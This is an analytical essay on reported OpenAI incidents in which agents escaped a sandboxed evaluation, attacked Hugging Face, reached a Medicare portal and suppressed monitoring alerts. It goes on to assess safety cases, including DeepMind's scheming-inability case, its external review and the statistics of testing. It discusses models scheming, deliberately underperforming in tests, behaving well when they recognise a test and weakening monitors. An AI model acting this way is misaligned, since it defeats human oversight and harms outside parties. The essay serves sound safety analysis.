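On 18 June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the intrusion in a series of admissions that followed a much larger incident in July.

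In that incident, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day.

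The third incident, on 20 September, was smaller. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a configuration fault gave a model in training limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the model contacted an outside chatbot, and that another model, which OpenAI uses to monitor training, detected this.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Training run |
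|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 11–13 July | 20 September |
| How OpenAI learned of it | In August, at least six weeks later | On 20 July, after the victim's announcement | From an automated monitor |
| Disclosure | 10 September, to the Australian government | 21 July, to the public | By 25 September, to the public |
| Next change of practice | 16 September: a new process for reporting incidents internally | 18 August: a pause in some training and plans for a new framework | 1 October: training resumed without internet access |
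| Type of hazard already listed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The changes in the table are the next ones that OpenAI announced, and not necessarily responses to that incident alone.

### A listed hazard, detected late

OpenAI had listed this type of hazard three weeks before the first of these incidents. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user" in its definition of loss of control, and the Preparedness Framework had listed undermining safeguards as a research category since April 2025. The framework also described the main protection, running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with restricted outward connections.

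California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called it "unprecedented", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both could be right, because the company had foreseen that a model might evade its controls, but the tiers in its framework describe what a single model can do, and in July hundreds of agents worked together. Waymo's engineers similarly knew about freeway construction but not about the particular closures their software would fail to handle.

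The frameworks also have a more basic weakness, because the evaluations that determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards can themselves expose outsiders to the model's dangers, as happened in July. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to released models, and only "in some cases" to those the company uses internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that cybersecurity was the only category in which a high capability triggered safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intend. A model whose cyber abilities were still being tested could therefore do harm before the test result triggered stronger safeguards.

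The Medicare access came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had detected it within two weeks, the company would have had more than a week to look for the same weakness elsewhere. It might not have found the right one, but by August the warning was too late to prevent the July attack.

Shorter legal deadlines wouldn't have helped, because they start when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI told the Australian government 10 to 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out. It might have met a 15-day limit but would have missed a 72-hour one. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Code direct reports to Californian, New York and European authorities, so a company could meet all their deadlines without telling Australia.

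### What OpenAI changed

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had already introduced new monitoring, which added a computing overhead of about 20%. None of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November was the new framework.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, the company introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider reports that if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers. This protection doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing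 what the model might do wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now also trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new environment. It concluded from the July attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Detection seems to have improved. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the June access, learned of the July incident from the victim's announcement, and caught the September incident with a monitor. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the table can't include undetected incidents. According to the Californian complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which means that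 monitoring may miss the most important incidents.

### How many incidents there were

On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the new internal process and six more cases. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

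If the figures are right, about two thirds of the known incidents were not made public, which limits risk estimation as well as accountability. With all 80 incidents sorted by cause, an analyst could make a Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will have a new cause. The estimate would be crude because the models and safeguards changed over the period, but outsiders can't make even a crude estimate from 27 cases that the company selected.

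The lawsuit relies on laws that do not list AI dangers. It alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which California law defines as interference with rights that a community shares. Such laws can cover harms that no framework or AI statute names, but they are slow and apply only once the danger has become visible. The state seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant under its business practices law, so the court orders it wants on OpenAI's testing would matter far more.

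ITPro reports that OpenAI has also invited four organisations to study its models and systems from within, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train. These assignments could well reveal new causes of loss of control, but they are less likely to reveal other kinds of danger, because all four concern loss of control, which OpenAI had already listed as a hazard.

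## Whether residual-risk arguments work for frontier models

A developer can test a model for every danger on its list and still need an argument that the results make the model safe enough to use. Since 2024, several groups have tried to write that argument as a safety case. Feakins and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2024, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, and to later work by Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. The example cases in their survey use three kinds of argument:

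- Inability: the model can't do what the harm would require.
- Control: safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm.
- Alignment: the model would not try.

An inability argument is attractive when the list of hazards is incomplete. If a model can't find unknown flaws in software, nobody has to list the hospitals and power companies it might attack by exploiting them. Control arguments have a similar advantage, since cutting off a model's network access works regardless of the model's goals. Neither kind of argument requires the developer to show what those goals are, which is much harder to test. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This keeps the argument manageable but leaves smaller harms for others to address.

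### An inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Write $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and $A$ for basic situational awareness, which is roughly a model's ability to work out what it is and where it is running, and to use that knowledge. The argument is

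$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacks at least one of them. DeepMind supported the second claim with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If harm requires both abilities, developers don't need to list every way a scheming model could do damage. DeepMind compared models with employees to argue that the stealth required would be exceptional. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

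An outside team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed the case and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people worked on it about one day a week for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then checked the logic, drew a model of the system, worked out its own routes to severe harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind had relied too heavily on tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation running it.

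The reviewers found a good counterexample to the comparison with employees. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. This required no stealth, because the update had passed the ordinary checks. The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code, but that is less than half of the $1 billion threshold they set for severe harm.

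The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted half of them. They include:

| Reason for doubt | Who noted it first | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Reviewers | A narrower claim |
| Software around the model may supply knowledge or concealment that the model lacks | Reviewers | Tests of the whole system |
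| A model may act too fast for its overseers | DeepMind | Better evidence about oversight, or a lower threshold for stealth |
| The model may have underperformed deliberately in the tests | DeepMind | Methods for drawing out hidden abilities |

Another defeater is that either ability alone might be enough to cause harm, so the reviewers want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. Even this would not establish the top claim, because some of the routes to harm that the reviewers describe require neither ability. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access to live systems, and a colleague might then approve a bad change the agent wrote. DeepMind could exclude such accidents by narrowing the claim to scheming, but another safety case would then have to cover them.

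The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests in the whole set. They thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim and two counted weakly against it. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

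Neither DeepMind nor the reviewers assessed confidence in the top claim. The reviewers left this out because they think it is most useful once the logic is sound and developers have answered the defeaters. They ask developers to at least identify the weakest parts of a case.

Under their rule for residual doubt, a defeater may remain only if the developer has assessed its risk, communicated that risk, and accepted it with reasons. DeepMind expected its case to hold for the near future despite the known defeaters, but it neither estimated their risks nor explained why those risks were acceptable, so under the rule nobody could accept them. The rule resembles the requirement that somebody decide about each open entry in a hazard log before release. It is harder to apply to deliberate underperformance, because nobody has a good way to estimate its probability. A developer could satisfy the rule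 by inventing a number, which would be worse than admitting that the doubt is unresolved.

The review may be too harsh if DeepMind meant the case only as research. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment, and they judged it as though it had. Some of their complaints are only about departures from their preferred notation, but the problems with the employee comparison and the tests would matter in any notation.

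### Searching without a boundary

Engineers can judge whether a search was sufficient only if they know what it had to cover. DeepMind's case applied to "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers modelled the system as eleven parts, including tools, memory, access controls and human reviewers, but DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

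A general-purpose model has no fixed boundary, because customers connect it to software its developer has never seen. An agent with 20 tools has 1,140 possible combinations of three tools. If a customer adds ten more tools, the number rises to 4,060, and the developer may not know that the new tools exist.

Broad risk categories help, but they can miss hazards that involve more than one category. The reviewers point out that DeepMind's framework omits combinations of risks, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. Listed risks can also change. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in longer inputs and so becomes better at tasks for which it has seen no examples. They want developers to search for such changes as well as for new categories.

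### What counts as one trial

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) try out a way of making safety decisions on a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work beside people and wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. They set a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 probability that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million.

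By the zero-event rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{0.0001} \approx 30{,}000$$

independent trials without such harm. The difficulty depends on what one trial is. Suppose a popular service handles 100 million conversations a day, and RobotCorp's agent completes 10,000 coding tasks in three months:

| One trial | Time for 30,000 trials | What a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean |
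|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Under a minute | 10,000 harmful conversations a day |
| A coding task | Nine months | One harmful task every three months |
| A three-month deployment at one company | 7,500 years | Among 1,000 companies, one case of unacceptable harm every two and a half years |

RobotCorp's target applies to a whole deployment, and counting tasks instead of deployments does not make it easier to meet. If the 10,000 tasks are equally risky, each can have at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of causing unacceptable harm. Testing that would take 300 million tasks, which is again 7,500 years of work for one company.

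Even three months is too short to learn a trial's outcome, because the definition of unacceptable harm covers the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. If the robots last ten years, one trial takes ten years to finish.

The target also needs a benchmark. Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters to RobotCorp's safety case. One is that the 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation or confidence assessment. They rate this problem as moderate and leave it open.

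A company could try to derive a target from the minimum endogenous mortality criterion, which lets a new system add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to anyone's risk of death. RobotCorp's target is about 1 in 2,500 a year for the whole deployment. If each harmful event killed one person, and 1,000 people shared the risk equally, each would face a risk of 1 in 2.5 million a year, well within the limit. If only 20 people shared it, each would face 1 in 50,000, twice the limit. The same target could therefore easily meet the criterion in a large factory but fail it in a small laboratory.

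Barrett and colleagues divide the target among causes, much as British regulators did for Concorde. They allow half for human malice, which they leave to a separate safety case. ISO 21448 also leaves deliberate abuse to other work, but for a frontier model it is one of the main dangers. They split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's own computer systems, yet the draft allots scheming's full share to the code alone. The team says it has not yet settled the shares.

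No company could test these smaller limits by counting deployments, so most of the support would have to come from safeguards. DeepMind's reviewers similarly write that safety assurance for severe harm typically requires failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. They give no unit for this figure. Aviation's one in a billion is per flight hour, and a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent to a flight hour.

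### Copies, tests and people

If 30,000 companies each ran the agent for three months to finish the trials together, their results would not be independent, because they would all be running the same model. Suppose that in each quarter there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone discovers an attack that works on every copy, causing all 30,000 companies to fail at once. The expected number of failures per quarter is three, the same as if each company had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, about 95% of quarters would have at least one, so the companies would soon see the problem. With the shared weakness, almost every quarter would have none, so for causes like this, a quarter without failures is closer to one trial than to 30,000.

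Copies of a model can also act together. DeepMind's reviewers warned in April 2026 that many copies with limited access might together have nearly as much access as a network administrator. Three months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A car brakes under a gantry whether or not engineers are recording it, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then $n$ trials without harm include only $(1-r)n$ that reveal how it behaves in service, and the 95% limit on the rate of harm becomes

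$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

The results support a limit of only 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests, and no limit if it recognises all of them. To correct for this, the developer has to estimate $r$ for a model that may also hide that it recognises tests. The reviewers add that tests for stealth will work only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model will pass them. DeepMind gave no argument that this had not already happened.

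In RobotCorp's defeater table, a model recognising that it is being tested is a serious problem for the inability argument but does not apply to the control argument. This is reasonable because RobotCorp would test its code checks with harmful changes planted by people, so the result wouldn't depend on the model's behaviour. But the planted changes might be easier to catch than any a capable model would write.

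The behaviour of the people around a model also changes. An engineer who has approved 500 good changes will probably read the next one less carefully. If reviewers catch 95% of harmful changes at first and 80% a year later, four times as many get through, even if the model is the same. Barrett and colleagues list changes in employees' behaviour as a serious doubt that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve. That seems too pessimistic for this example, because the company could keep planting harmful changes and measure how many its reviewers catch. It would still miss any change in behaviour it had not thought to measure.

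The average failure rate in ordinary use does not predict how often a safeguard will fail against attackers, because attackers adapt deliberately. A safeguard that fails for one request in a million will rarely fail for ordinary users, but an attacker can send a million requests automatically and publish the one that works. Everyone who copies it may then get past the safeguard almost every time.

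### When updating comes too late

Updating a safety case limits harm only if somebody notices the problem early and can still stop it. If RobotCorp found that its agent had been scheming, it would suspend the agent and withdraw the code the agent had written since the last verified version. Barrett and colleagues note that harmful code would stay in the company's software from acceptance until removal. Robots already sold with that code are a further problem.

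DeepMind's reviewers describe a slower danger, in which a model that helps write a company's monitoring software could weaken it slightly and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months or years later. Engineers might have no incident to learn from in between, and they won't find the weakness in the logs if it is a gap in what gets logged. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this route as low to moderate but rising. They consider a similar decline in monitoring highly plausible even without scheming, if engineers let AI write more and more of the software and gradually stop understanding it.

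DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months but set no measurable conditions for reopening it. The reviewers want specific triggers, such as a new model version, a jump in test results or a wider deployment. Four months may be too long without such triggers, since OpenAI took more than a third of that time to learn of the Medicare intrusion.

Inability arguments are especially likely to go out of date because developers are working to improve the abilities in question. Being able to plan and to understand what people know makes a model more useful, but also better at deceiving them. Barrett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason to expect inability arguments to stop being viable for the most capable systems.

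### Whether the format helps

Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. They object to basing the argument that a model is safe to deploy on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished product. The case for an aircraft engine's safety depends on decisions made throughout its design as well as on tests.

One proposal is for developers to keep a hazard log and manage risk from the start of development until they retire the model. They would remove hazards where possible, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, they could filter dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add further safeguards because neither measure is perfect.

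This would help with some of the gaps in DeepMind's published case, which had no hazard log and no quantitative assessment of residual risk, but it would not solve the problem of unlisted hazards. Feakins and colleagues give an example argument that a frontier system will not lead to catastrophe, and it discusses only two hazards, deceptive alignment and weapons capabilities. They say these are two of many, so the example is just a sketch, but a finished version would still need an argument that its list of hazards was long enough.

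They also suggest ALARP for cases where a model has a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite. But if the severity is infinite, no cost of preventing it can be grossly disproportionate, so a developer following the principle could never stop adding safeguards. ALARP can help only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that safety cases help people reason well. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argued in 2025 that the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The Nimrod's safety case shows why he might be right. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies to how frontier developers have used the format.

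The DeepMind review gives some support to each side. The reviewers could challenge the comparison with employees directly because DeepMind had stated it as a separate claim. A report of test scores might have left it unstated. But many of the reviewers' main doubts came up on their first reading of the paper, before the formal analysis. Their attempt to weigh the evidence formally was useful as an exercise, but they say its outputs were not useful. A plain risk report that stated its assumptions might have worked nearly as well.

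A safety case can also be so polished that its approver doesn't notice how little she understands, especially if AI wrote parts of it. Barrett and colleagues would require her to show that she can explain the argument, reason through it, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she doesn't understand and record whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she must resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or withhold the decision. This is a sensible way to handle known gaps, but the list can't include gaps she hasn't noticed. The team tried the approach in a 12-week role-play at RobotCorp. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not try them.

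OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation during training partly addresses the complaint that developers make their safety argument only at deployment. It also fits the recent incidents better, since the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and the September breach during training. But during training, a developer has to make that argument about a model whose abilities are still growing. Test results may soon be out of date, so the argument would have to depend mostly on containment, which failed in July.

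### Narrow and open-ended uses

The older arguments are much more likely to work when the use is narrow. Suppose a company uses a model to answer billing questions and lets it refund up to £50 per customer. Each reply counts as one trial, and the company can compare the model's mistakes with those of human clerks. If 30,000 randomly chosen replies contain no serious mistake, the rate of serious mistakes for that version and those customers is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A wrong refund shows up in the accounts and costs little. A fraudster who finds a trick could repeat it, but a daily limit on total refunds would restrict the loss, even if nobody had anticipated the trick.

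Now suppose the company gives the same model access to the web, the customer database and the payment system, and lets it settle complaints however it likes. One trial might be a week of connected actions, with no clear human benchmark. The model could also leak private data that nobody can get back. The 30,000 billing replies would be very weak evidence of how the model would behave with this access.

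RobotCorp's team had to narrow its plans in a similar way. It first considered using the model throughout the company and could not make a safety case work. It then limited the model to a coding agent for product developers and planned several controls:

- every code change must match an approved requirement;
- different checking tools examine the code in an environment the agent can't alter;
- two people review each safety-related change, without first seeing the agent's explanation;
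- the robots have physical limits that software can't override.

The physical limits are the strongest protection against unlisted causes. A robot arm that can't move fast or push hard is unlikely to kill anyone, whether the bad code came from scheming, a mistake or a cause nobody considered. The team did not yet have evidence that the controls work, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on it. The RobotCorp example shows how narrowing a use can make a residual-risk argument possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has completed one.

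DeepMind's safety case was little help to RobotCorp, the fictional company. It relied on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get with the model. Its threshold for severe harm, as the reviewers defined it, was also a hundred times RobotCorp's limit on financial loss. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give customers a safety case for the model as a component, as makers of industrial safety equipment do. It would state the conditions for safe use, the known ways the model fails, and what the model could do if it worked against its user. A customer with a narrow use could build on this and add its own controls. Such a safety case would be much less useful for an agent sold to do almost any task on almost any computer, because the developer could not state the conditions for safe use without ruling out many of the tasks that customers bought the agent for.
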